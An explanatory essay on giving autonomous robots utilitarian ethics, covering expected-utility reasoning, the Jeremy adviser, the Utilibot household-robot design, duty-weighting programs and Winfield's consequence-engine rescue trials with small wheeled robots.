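# Utilitarian ethics in autonomous robots: can a machine make moral decisions in the moment as people do?

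## What does it mean to give a robot utilitarian ethics?

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classic form in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as a theory about how people and governments should act. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to give machines ethical reasoning, have since taken it up as a theory for robots.

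An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it before a deadline. The deadline may be a fraction of a second for a car with a pedestrian in front of it, or several minutes for a machine searching a collapsed building. A robot decides "in the moment" when it cannot consult a person first, because the radio link is down or the answer would come too late. An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses its actions, without human input at that moment.

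Not everyone thinks engineers should build such machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) point out that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and that nobody tried to make either safe by giving it moral reasoning. Their point is reasonable where a designer can foresee the danger, but it helps less with a rescue robot that has to leave somebody behind, because no guard or sensor can decide whom to leave. For hard cases, they would rather leave the choice to a person, as with Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and warns of a possible heart attack while the human operator stays in charge. But where no operator can be consulted, the only way to avoid a moral choice by the machine is not to use it there, which they would also consider.

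Building a robot that follows utilitarian ethics raises two questions. The first is whether a machine with limited computing power could find the act with the best expected consequences in the time available. The second is whether the right standard for judging its decisions is a well-functioning human agent, who faces the same deadline with a slower and very different brain.

### Three claims in one theory

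Utilitarianism combines three claims. The first, consequentialism, is that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, not on what happened before it or what kind of act it is. The second is welfarism, which Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defines as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it, where "utility" means a person's well-being. The third is that utilities should be added up, with a benefit of a given size counting equally whoever receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic theory further, into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a person can give up one and keep the others.

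Each of the three parts of utilitarianism creates work for a programmer. Consequentialism requires the robot to forecast what would follow from each act open to it. Welfarism requires a scale of well-being, and philosophers do not agree on one. Some count pleasure and pain, some count the satisfaction of desires, and some list things that are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Even with an agreed scale, the programmer would still need a way to compare one person's well-being with another's. Jones's choices can show what he prefers, but not whether he wants it more than Smith wants the opposite. A designer will probably avoid these problems by using a substitute measure, such as lives saved or injuries avoided.

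Summing utilities is easy to program, but giving everyone equal weight in the sum can still produce unequal shares. Sen imagines dividing income between a disabled man and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. The sum is highest when the wizard gets the larger share, so the disabled man receives less money as well as getting less utility from each unit of it. A utilitarian robot handing out blankets or medicine would likewise favour whoever benefits most per item. That is often the neediest person, but the theory does not guarantee it.

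### Acts, rules and chances

Utilitarians disagree about whether to judge individual acts or general rules by their consequences. Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no available alternative would do more good. Rule utilitarianism holds that an act is right if the best rules permit it. An act-utilitarian robot would compare the consequences of the actions available to it, whereas a rule-utilitarian robot would check those actions against a list of rules, which someone had compiled by asking which rules would do the most good if everyone accepted them.

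The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* describes two standing objections to rule utilitarianism. The first is "rule worship", which means sticking to a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. The second is that the theory collapses into act utilitarianism. A guest article on the website Reducing Suffering applies the second objection to machines. If we want the rules with the best consequences, it argues, the single rule "do whatever has the best consequences" would seem to beat any longer list. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) offers grounds for a reply. Rules can have drawbacks besides the acts they lead to. People must learn them, apply them without blundering, and be able to rely on one another to keep them, and the one-rule code does badly on all three counts. Robots need almost no effort to learn rules, since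 software can be copied, but the other difficulties remain. Collapse therefore seems a greater threat for robots than for people, but hardly a certain one.

Utilitarians also disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual or its expected consequences. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. Judged by actual consequences, Alice acted wrongly, though no one would blame her; judged by expected consequences, she acted rightly. Designs for utilitarian robots depend on expected consequences because only that standard can guide an agent when it is choosing.

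Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome of an act multiplied by its probability, then summed:

EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In Hooker's example, an act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3, so its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The probabilities could be those the agent believes, those people around the agent believe, or those the available evidence supports. This choice can determine whether a robot's act counts as right. If a robot enters a room that it rated as safe because nobody had cleaned its camera, the act was right according to the robot's stored estimates but wrong according to the evidence a clean lens would have provided.

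### One trapped person or three

A rescue robot has reached a collapsed building and has time for a single attempt. In one direction lies one trapped person, whom it has a 0.9 chance of getting out alive. In the other lie three people together, and the chance of getting them out is 0.4. Assume that the three live or die as a group, and that anyone the robot does not reach will die. If we let each life count as one unit, the sums are short:

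- one person: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 expected lives saved
- three people: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 expected lives saved

So the robot goes to the three, even though that attempt fails 60% of the time, against 10% for the other. Over a hundred such emergencies, this policy would save about 120 people instead of 90. If the estimated chance of saving the three were 30%, the two options would tie, and below that the robot should go to the one person instead.

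Counting lives is a simplification, because utilitarianism sums well-being. Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, discusses a scene from the film *I, Robot* in which a robot saves a detective, with a 45% chance of success, rather than a young girl, with an 11% chance. If the robot had counted well-being, the girl's longer future and her family's grief would have weighed in her favour, but it would have chosen her only if they made her rescue worth a little over four times as much as his.

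The sum leaves out any duties that arise from what the robot has already done. If the robot found the lone victim first, many people would think she has some claim to be helped first. In the sum, this matters only because the rubble already cleared has raised her chance to 0.9. The robot may also have promised her over its loudspeaker that it will come to her next. For a utilitarian, a past promise counts only through the effects of breaking it. Those effects may be large if word spreads and trapped people stop believing what rescue machines tell them. But the other option is expected to save 0.3 more lives, and if the damage to trust comes to less than that, on this view the robot should break its promise. W. D. Ross objected to utilitarianism in 1930 because it requires people to break a promise for even a slight gain in total happiness.

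The most awkward omission is the difference between killing the lone victim and failing to reach her in time, which most people would see as a large moral difference. Suppose the only way to the three crosses a slab that will crush her when the robot drives over it. The robot would now kill her, but the figures would stay the same because she was going to die anyway if the robot went to the others.

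Utilitarians reply to this objection in different ways. Some accept the theory's verdict and distrust the intuition against it, arguing that our moral reactions developed in ordinary situations and are a poor guide to very unusual ones. Others change the theory of value so that a killing counts as worse than other deaths. A programmer could follow either approach but has to know which one to use.

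### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Many arguments about utilitarian robots confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, whether or not the agent thinks about it when choosing. A decision procedure is the set of steps an agent follows to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers do not calculate the forces before they swing. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction to answer critics who thought they had refuted the theory by showing how hard it is to apply. He argued that they had found fault with a decision procedure, while the theory is an account of what makes acts right. Bentham had already said that nobody should expect his calculus to "be strictly pursued previously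 to every moral judgment".

Careful utilitarian calculation can be the wrong choice by the utilitarian criterion, because gathering the necessary information takes time. The rescue example gave the robot that information at the start. According to Hooker, a full calculation requires knowing the available acts, their possible consequences, and the value and probability of those consequences. In a real building, the robot would have to find these out while people were running short of air. Suppose that both chances of rescue, initially 0.9 and 0.4, fall by 0.1 for every minute the robot spends surveying. After two minutes they are 0.7 and 0.2, so the expected number of lives saved is 0.7 for the one person and 0.6 for the group of three, and the robot correctly sets off towards the one person. If it had tossed a coin at the start to decide which way to go, the expected number would have been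 1.05.

According to Hooker, this is why nearly all consequentialists recommend that people live mostly by ordinary rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking, with an overriding rule to prevent disaster. Two-level utilitarianism develops this idea, and Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls this family of views "indirect utilitarianism". Part of Hooker's case concerns human failings that a robot might lack, such as a bias in our own favour when we estimate harm to others. But his points about missing information and lost time apply to any agent.

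When the criterion for right action is separate from the procedure for making decisions, the best procedure can lead to a wrong act. Hooker imagines an employee whose boss asks whether she left early yesterday. She follows the rule against lying and admits it, and the only result is bad feeling between them. She used the best procedure, but her act was wrong by the act-utilitarian criterion. Hooker also compares two procedures that each produce a thousand acts. With the first, 990 of the acts are the best available and ten are disasters. With the second, every act falls slightly short of the best. The second may well do more good overall, though it never picks the right act. So when testing a robot, the share of cases in which it found the best option could be a poor measure of how well it serves people.

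### What kind of agent the robot would be

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. Most writers on machine ethics know this classification, and lawyers have begun to turn to it. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

- An **ethical impact agent** is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time qualifies.
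- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor's examples include cash machines that check the available funds and aircraft systems that warn the pilot of the ground.
- An **explicit ethical agent** identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and works out what it should do, including when principles conflict.
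- A **full ethical agent** can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. A normal adult human is the standard case.

A robot that estimates how much well-being is at stake in each of its options and picks the one with the largest total is an explicit agent, at least if it can do so across a range of situations. It doesn't need consciousness for that, just as a chess program doesn't need it to find a good move. Moor thinks researchers should aim for explicit agents, because implicit ones are too modest a goal and full ones may never exist. He suggests using them in disaster relief, where robots would decide whom to help first.

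Whether a robot is an implicit or explicit ethical agent depends on where the calculation takes place. Suppose engineers simulate thousands of collapses in their office, conclude that "go to the largest group within fifty metres" saves the most lives, and install only that instruction. Their robot might satisfy a utilitarian criterion better than a machine that calculates on the spot, but it would still be an implicit agent, because nothing inside it represents anybody's welfare. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), classes his own laboratory robot as explicit because it simulates the results of its possible actions before choosing among them. He concedes that its rules for minimising harm are hard-coded and that it cannot justify its choices afterwards, and he calls it an "ethical zombie". One could reasonably place such a machine nearer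 the boundary than he does.

### Why the theory attracted engineers

Utilitarianism reduces moral choice to one quantity, and Bentham even proposed a method for calculating it. Grau easily sees why this would appeal to programmers, and cites the Utilibot, a proposed mobile robot based on the theory. Winfield's reason is more practical. He can estimate consequences with a simulation, but finds it much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. The guest article on Reducing Suffering adds that artificial intelligence already uses utility and reward functions defined over states of the world, so consequentialist ethics fits the tools engineers already have. Other theories depend on distinctions, such as that between causing a death and allowing one, that are difficult to state precisely enough for a machine.

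Impartiality is attractive too. After a disaster, relief may go first to people who have connections or complain the loudest. Moor suggests that a robot might distribute it more competently and fairly than people did after Hurricane Katrina.

These are good reasons to start with utilitarianism, but they do not show that it is true, and the easy arithmetic is somewhat deceptive. According to the same guest article, rules of duty also have an engineering advantage, because they need no deep calculation of outcomes and people can predict what a machine that follows them will do. Its author also thinks that computing all the consequences of an act is impractical even for a superintelligent robot. It is hard to estimate the 0.4 from a camera image of broken concrete before the air runs out, even though multiplying it by three is trivial.

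## How would a utilitarian robot choose an action?

Jeremy, an early program named after Jeremy Bentham, applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, which measures well-being as pleasure minus displeasure. A person supplies all the estimates, and the program does only the arithmetic. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson created it with two computer scientists, Michael Anderson and Chris Armen. The project's website, *Machine Ethics*, dates it to a workshop in 2004.

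### Jeremy's arithmetic

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe what a user of Jeremy does. She types in an action and the name of a person it affects. She then chooses one of five levels of pleasure for that person, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. She repeats this for each person and each action she is considering. Jeremy converts the levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the levels of likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and adds up the results:

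score of an action = sum, over everyone affected, of (pleasure × likelihood)

Suppose Maria is considering a party on a weeknight. She would very likely enjoy it a lot, which gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Her neighbour would hate the noise but may be away, which gives −2 × 0.5 = −1. The total is 0.6. A quiet dinner would very likely please her somewhat (1 × 0.8 = 0.8), with a small chance of mildly annoying the neighbour (−1 × 0.2 = −0.2), which also totals 0.6. Jeremy would present both actions as equally right, as the theory requires.

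Each person can contribute only thirteen different scores, so ties will be fairly common when few people are involved. An adviser can leave a tie to its user, but a robot has to choose. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports Michael Anderson's view that when duties are nearly balanced and time is up, the robot should pick either one. A utilitarian can accept this for ties, because the two acts are equally good.

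Jeremy's input screen has no entry for duration, although the full algorithm multiplies intensity by duration as well as by probability. This omission can reverse the result. Suppose one gift would very likely give someone a day of intense pleasure, and another would very likely give them thirty days of mild pleasure. Without duration, the intense pleasure scores 1.6 and the mild one 0.8. Multiplying by the number of days raises the mild pleasure's score to 24 and leaves the other at 1.6. Bentham's own list, as given in LibreTexts' *Hedonic Calculus*, also includes how remote a pleasure is, how likely it is to lead to further pleasures, and whether pain will accompany it. A careful user could allow for some of these factors in her estimates, but Jeremy doesn't prompt her to.

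Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, because it can calculate strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. This conclusion depends heavily on their condition that the machine has the data a person would need. Jeremy has no sensors and no model of what actions cause. If Maria forgets that her neighbour has a new baby, Jeremy will leave the baby out of its calculation, and if she exaggerates her own enjoyment, it will use the exaggerated figure.

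This is partly why they began with an adviser instead of a robot. A person can give an adviser information that a machine would struggle to collect. An adviser can also serve a small group of users in a limited range of situations, and the public will probably accept it more readily than a machine that acts by itself. Finally, when experts in ethics disagree about a dilemma, an adviser can leave the decision to its user. A robot that must act before anyone answers has to collect the information and handle the disputed dilemmas itself.

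The three researchers soon gave up the theory as well, objecting that it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They turned to a set of separate duties, following Ross, but still used Jeremy's measures of intensity, duration and the number of people affected to judge how far an action satisfies or violates a duty.

### The four parts of the Utilibot

Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, tried to fill in what Jeremy leaves to its user. His Utilibot is a design for a household robot that would mop floors, make tea, clean worktops and call for help if its owner fell ill. He started from the dangers of the home, where falls, poisoning and fires or burns are the leading causes of fatal accidents. Another home robot, Care-O-bot, used duplicate sensors and restricted movements to guard against such dangers. Cloos thought hard-coded precautions would not be enough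 for a robot that learns new tasks, so he wanted the Utilibot to judge for itself which action was safest.

He adopted act utilitarianism as the criterion of rightness and used decision theory, the mathematics of choosing by expected utility, as the decision procedure. The Wellnet, the part that chooses the action, has four modules.

The first module, the User Network, estimates the owner's health. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect given its causes. For example, an arrow runs from hypertension to stroke, and others run from stroke to numbness and to changes in the heart trace. The initial probabilities come from experts and medical statistics, and the owner's answers to a health questionnaire adjust them. She also wears a monitor that transmits her heart trace, blood pressure, temperature, breathing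 and blood oxygen.

Cloos makes the network dynamic by repeating the diagram for successive moments and linking each moment to the next. The robot can then estimate her current health and how it will change. It updates these estimates by particle filtering. It keeps many guesses about her present state, moves each one forward by one time step, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest readings.

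Cloos expects vital signs, risk factors and symptoms together to give the robot "a high degree of certitude". That seems optimistic for rare emergencies. Suppose, for illustration, that a stroke begins in one of every 100,000 hours of this owner's life, and that a worrying heart trace appears in 90% of strokes and 0.1% of ordinary hours. When the trace appears, the chance that she is having a stroke is still only about 0.9%, because ordinary hours are far more common. If she then reports numbness, and we assume that numbness is fifty times as likely during a stroke as at other times, whatever the trace shows, the chance rises to about 31%. Cloos has the robot question her, which is well worth the few seconds it takes, but the robot may still have to act while a stroke is the less likely explanation.

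The Environment Network applies the same methods to the house. It holds information about poisons, medicines, gases, sharp objects and appliances, and maps where they are and how likely an injury is in each place. For example, it includes the probability of a fall in the kitchen when the floor is wet.

The third module, the Decision Network, combines the first two and adds the robot's possible actions and the utilities of their outcomes. A separate store of tasks supplies the actions, along with each one's requirements and effects. To heat water, for instance, the robot needs water and a hot stove. For a single decision, the robot can then choose the action with the highest expected utility, as the rescue robot did in the collapsed building.

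The robot often has to plan a sequence of actions, because mopping now changes what it can safely do an hour later. The fourth module, the Wellnet Planner, therefore models the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how that state came about. A robot that plans this way would therefore ignore its own promises unless the designer had made "has promised" part of the state.

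A policy assigns an action to every state. The value of a state s under a policy is its reward plus the expected value of what follows:

V(s) = R(s) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward, a is the action that the policy prescribes in s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum runs over every state that might come next. Designers often multiply later values by a number slightly below one, so that more distant rewards count for less.

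The planner looks for the best policy by policy iteration. It starts with any policy and calculates the value of every state under it. Then it checks, for each state, whether a different action would do better given those values. If so, it changes the policy and recalculates, stopping when no change would help. Solving a large model can take a lot of computing, but once the policy exists, the robot only has to look up the action for its current state.

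This requires the robot to know which state it is in, but the User Network may only have given it a 31% chance of a stroke. Cloos avoids this problem in the first version by placing the robot in a smart home or laboratory with enough sensors to observe every relevant state. Those sensors could detect a wet floor, but they would not show what is happening inside somebody's brain.

### Should the robot mop the floor?

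Cloos wants the robot to mop when its owner is least likely to walk through the kitchen. It would consult her calendar and its record of her habits, or simply ask her. He gives no figures for this case, so the following ones are invented:

- chance that she walks through while the floor is wet: 0.3
- chance that she falls if she does: 0.05
- utility of a fall: −400
- reward for a clean floor: +5

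The expected harm is 0.3 × 0.05 × 400 = 6. Mopping now is therefore worth 5 − 6 = −1, and if leaving the floor dirty is worth 0, the robot leaves it. If the designer had set the reward at 7 instead of 5, mopping would be worth +1 and the robot would start at once, even though the owner, the floor and the risk were the same. The medical statistics only set the threshold at 6, and someone still has to decide whether a clean floor is worth more or less than that.

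The robot can do better by looking ahead. Suppose its owner sometimes naps, and that during a nap the chance of her walking through falls to 0.05. The expected harm is then 1, so mopping is worth 4. Suppose also that each hour of waiting with a dirty floor subtracts 1 point, and that while she is up, there is an even chance each hour that she goes to lie down.

Policy iteration can begin with the policy "mop at once, whatever she is doing". Under it, the state in which she is up is worth −1 and the state in which she is napping is worth 4. The planner now checks what waiting would be worth while she is up:

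−1 + (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

That is higher than −1, so the planner changes the policy to "wait while she is up, mop when she naps". Under the new policy, the value V of the state in which she is up satisfies V = −1 + (0.5 × 4) + 0.5V, which gives V = 2. No further change would improve the policy, so the planner stops.

A considerate person would do the same, and the robot did so without any rule about naps. But the result depends on the penalty for delay, which the designer also sets. If the penalty for an hour with a dirty floor is 3 points instead of 1, waiting scores −1.5 in the first check, which is worse than the −1 for mopping, so the robot mops while she is still walking about.

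Designers can easily get such numbers badly wrong, because the numbers look harmless by themselves. On Cloos's scale, death has a utility of −1000, so a robot that values a clean floor at 5 should accept up to a 1 in 200 chance that cleaning it will kill its owner. Probably no designer who chose 5 would have meant to allow that risk, but a planner would still use the number in its calculations. A designer who would tolerate a risk of only one in ten million would have to set the reward at 0.0001.

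Cloos also uses rewards to settle conflicts between speed and safety. In an emergency, finding the phone or the patient carries a large positive reward and every other state carries a large negative one, so that the robot does not take a longer, more cautious route. This makes sense when only the patient's survival is at stake. If a visitor is standing in the corridor, how large the reward should be depends on how hard the robot might hit him.

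### The scale of well-being

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that robots could not obey a law against harming people because nobody could build one perceptive enough to recognise "harm". Cloos replied by proposing to measure harm through vital signs. On his scale, +1000 is optimal vital signs and −1000 is death. A body temperature of 108°F or more, which he treats as fatal, scores −1000, and a high fever of 104°F might score −800. He says the scale is not arbitrary because the values are the same for the whole species, as with an optimal blood pressure of 120/80.

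We may be able to learn from biology where the optimum lies, but not how bad it is to be some distance from it. The robot needs to know how bad each outcome is to calculate expected utility, because the calculation weighs outcomes against one another by their probabilities. Suppose a robot could either leave its owner with a fever of 104°F or give her a treatment with an 85% chance of killing her and a 15% chance of restoring her to perfect health. The fever scores −800. The treatment scores (0.85 × −1000) + (0.15 × 1000) = −700, so the robot would give it, but nearly everyone would rather have the fever. Cloos uses a scale suited to monitoring a patient as if it measured which risks are worth taking. One remedy would be to ask people what chance of death they would accept to escape various conditions, and to set the scores from their answers.

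Vital signs also leave out much of what makes an injury bad. Someone who breaks a hip may have a fairly normal pulse and blood pressure an hour later, although she may never walk properly again. If the designer scored a fall by its effect on her vital signs and arrived at −40 instead of −400, the expected harm of mopping would drop from 6 to 0.6, and the robot would mop in front of her. A frightening film would count against her well-being because it raises her heart rate, even if she loves such films.

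The planned second version would follow Bentham more closely by measuring pleasure and pain, partly through a questionnaire about how healthy the owner feels. The robot would suggest exercise, read to her and listen to her talk. Its planner would become a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot is uncertain of its state and acts on the probability of each state it might be in. Handling the suspected stroke already required this kind of planner.

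Another option would be to count satisfied preferences. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, a guest article on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that the need for formality forces us to discard many intuitions that stand in the way of a coherent ethical system. This is partly right, because a programmer has to define the measure of well-being precisely. But vital signs are also a formal measure, and they still lead to the wrong answer about a broken hip.

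The program described in Pontier and Hoorn's *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012) aims for the greatest total utility for everyone. Working out all the consequences would take too much computing, so the program estimates this total from three medical duties: respecting the patient's autonomy (weighted 1), avoiding harm (0.74) and doing good (0.52). It rates how far each action serves each duty, from −1 to 1, multiplies each rating by the duty's weight and adds up the results.

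In one of Pontier and Hoorn's test cases, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicine. Trying again to persuade him scores −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76, and accepting his refusal scores about −0.8, so the program recommends trying again, as expert ethicists do. In another case, the patient refuses for long-standing religious reasons. The experts say the doctor should accept this, but the weighted sum for acceptance is about −0.3, so the program would have recommended more persuasion. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. They defend the duties as a way of estimating utility, and perhaps they are right that people do better in the long run when doctors respect such decisions. But the extra 2 points are based on the experts' verdict, not on a measurement of how much good the rule does.

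The first version of the Utilibot monitors a single user, which makes the engineering easier but removes the part of utilitarianism that requires adding up the well-being of different people. If a visitor slips on the wet floor, the system has no data on the visitor's vital signs. The third version would aim at something close to happiness, and would add a second person and methods from game theory, which analyses choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its designer would have to compare one person's well-being with another's. Game theory can help to predict what two people will do, but it does not provide a common scale for their feelings. Good (1986), in *Ethical machines*, had already identified this comparison as a central problem for a machine that maximises expected utility, along with the weight it should give to future generations.

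### A design without trials

Cloos published a proposal but reported no trials. He suggested tests such as sending the robot a simulated heart trace while someone acts out the symptoms of a stroke, or placing a new cleaning product in the house to see whether the robot recognises the danger. These tests would show whether the networks detect what their designers present to them, but would give less evidence of whether the robot's choices make its owner better off. Engineers have since tested simpler robots in physical trials.

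One of the emergency actions Cloos proposes shows why testing the robot's arithmetic would not be enough. When the robot recognises a medical emergency, it should call an ambulance, give the patient a chewable aspirin, administer oxygen and transmit her vital signs. Cloos calls these actions "non-threatening", and says that aspirin greatly reduces the risk of death and "reinfarction" during a stroke. Reinfarction usually means a second heart attack, so he may have carried over advice about heart attacks. Some strokes come from a blocked artery and others from a bleeding one. Aspirin hinders clotting, so it can make bleeding worse, and a household robot cannot use symptoms and a heart trace to tell which kind of stroke a patient is having, because that normally takes a brain scan.

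Suppose that 85% of strokes come from a blockage and the other 15% from bleeding, and that early aspirin has an illustrative utility of +20 for a blockage and −200 for bleeding. Giving aspirin then has an expected utility of (0.85 × 20) − (0.15 × 200) = −13, so the robot should withhold it and let the hospital decide. The Decision Network could easily represent this, but a designer who believes aspirin is harmless will leave out the branch for bleeding. The robot will then calculate an expected utility of +20 and give her the tablet.

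### Separating the good from the right

The Utilibot's designer encodes a view of what is good in both the utilities in the Decision Network and the rewards in the planner. Cloos gives the example of a robot that sprays cleaning fluid near food. The designer attaches a negative reward to spraying the food, and the robot must learn in training to connect this with the later harm of poisoning. If the utilities and rewards do not agree, it may be difficult to tell which produced a bad decision.

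*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) separates predicting what an act will cause from judging whether it is right. Its program uses answer set programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and a solver finds the conclusions that fit them. The program has four models, and the first two contain no ethics. An action model works out what happens over time after each possible act, and a causal model traces which events are consequences of it. A model of the good then assigns values to events, and a model of the right uses those values, or a list of duties, to sort the acts into permissible and impermissible.

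For a utilitarian, the value of an event depends on how many people it affects, how much weight each of them has, and how important the value or right at stake is. The program multiplies these three numbers, adds up the good effects and subtracts the bad ones.

They tried this on an invented medical case, with three treatments and 100 patients for each:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
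|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma has a further complication, because 30 of its 50 cured patients survive only by receiving organs from the 30 it kills.

In the first run, curing people counted as good, killing them as bad, and leaving them unchanged as neither. Subtracting deaths from cures gave −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism permitted only Gamma. In the second run, Berreby and colleagues replaced the model of the good with one based on the right to life, in which any event that involves people without violating this right counts as good. The unchanged patients now counted in a treatment's favour. The totals became 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism permitted only Alpha. The rule for choosing was the same in both runs, so we can predict very little about what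 an act utilitarian robot will do until we know what it counts as good.

Because the models are separate, anyone who disagrees with the recommendation can see which part to dispute. They might object, for instance, that 65 people who remain ill should not count as 65 good results. The separation also makes errors in the theory of the right easier to see. In the program's version of rule utilitarianism, all three treatments fall under one rule about giving uncertain cures, and all are permissible if the rule does more good than harm in total. In the first run, the total is 20, so the program permits Alpha even though Alpha kills more people than it cures. Most rule utilitarians would ask whether a better rule is available, such as "give an uncertain cure only if it is likely to save more people than it kills".

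Berreby and colleagues wanted the program, rather than the programmer, to do the moral reasoning. They partly succeeded. Their program derives its verdicts from general principles and a description of the case, but the programmer still has to supply the weights, and they admit that choosing them is not trivial. The program also lacks two things a household robot would need. It treats the numbers of patients cured and killed as certain, and it assesses only one action in each simulation, so a robot using it could not work out that it should leave the floor until its owner is asleep.

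## What happened when robots that weigh consequences were tested?

Alan Winfield's "ethical zombie" was one of the first robots in physical trials to choose its actions by forecasting their consequences. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes three trials with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One robot, the rescuer, made its forecasts with a module called a consequence engine. The other robots stood in for people. They could avoid obstacles but could not detect the "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and they drove straight towards it.

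### Thirty forecasts every half-second

The engine runs twice a second. Each time, it takes the position and heading of every robot from a tracking system and simulates the next ten seconds for each of about thirty places the rescuer could drive to. In these simulations, a stand-in always continues in a straight line at its current speed. The engine then scores the results and passes them to the rescuer's controller.

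The number of actions the engine can test depends on the available computing power. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, or thirty forecasts of ten seconds each. A stand-in travels about 70 centimetres in ten seconds, so the engine could foresee a fall into the hole but very little beyond it. Even this was too much for the e-puck's own processor, so the engine ran on a laptop connected by WiFi. The hole's position was programmed in advance, which gave the rescuer almost perfect information about its small environment, much as the Utilibot would have had in its smart home.

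To explain the scoring, Winfield and colleagues describe a robot with four possible actions near a hole, and rate the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the action safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which is undesirable for both of them but keeps her out of the hole.

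Adding up the two columns would lead to the same choice, because the collision totals 8 and the next best actions total 10. But if the collision would wreck the robot, its total would be 14, so a robot that minimised the total would let her fall, while a robot following the rule would still save her. A utilitarian would side with the rule, at least if the robot has no feelings, since wrecking it costs money but does not directly reduce anyone's well-being.

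The scoring was more complicated in the physical trials, which used two mathematical functions. One favoured actions that took the rescuer towards its own goal. The other, which was stronger, applied when the simulation showed a stand-in heading for the hole, and favoured actions that took the rescuer towards that stand-in. The second function made the rescuer react faster, but it also built part of the answer into the scoring, as a rule of thumb to go towards whoever is in danger. That rule worked here because the stand-ins turn away from anything that comes close.

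When one stand-in was in danger, the rescuer left its path, came close enough to make the stand-in swerve away from the hole, and then continued to its own goal. This worked every time, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs they made. The test clearly demonstrates harm avoidance but hardly tests moral choice, because there was one stand-in to help and one way to help it, and helping required only a short detour.

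### Two people in danger

The researchers then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, gives the results of 33 runs:

- one stand-in saved: 16 runs
- both saved: 3 runs
- neither saved: 14 runs

According to Winfield, the rescuer clearly had time to save one stand-in even in the fourteen failures. It failed because it kept changing direction. It would set off towards one stand-in, then turn round when the engine detected the danger to the other. In the successful runs, small differences in starting position and timing usually meant that the engine detected the danger to one stand-in first, and the rescuer was well on its way before the engine detected the danger to the other.

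The dithering shows that the robot wrongly predicted its own movements. Each forecast assumed it would drive toward the same place for ten seconds, but it was committed only to the first half-second. The engine compared going all the way to the first one with going all the way to the second, and the robot then did neither.

The robot could instead remember what it is doing and change course only for a substantial gain. This would be a better remedy than running the engine less often, because the real stand-ins did not travel in perfectly straight lines, and with a single stand-in the frequent recalculation corrected the resulting errors as the rescuer approached. The 33 runs put 66 stand-ins in danger, and the rescuer saved 22 of them. If Winfield is right that there was always time to save one, a robot that chose one at random and kept to its choice would have saved at least 33.

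Winfield and colleagues gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should decide on one. This seems too cautious, since hardly any ethical theory implies that it is better to save neither person, even if choosing which one to save may be hard. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov, whose stories inspired the experiment, had already dealt with the problem. In one of his later novels, robots facing an exact tie choose at random and then stick to their choice.

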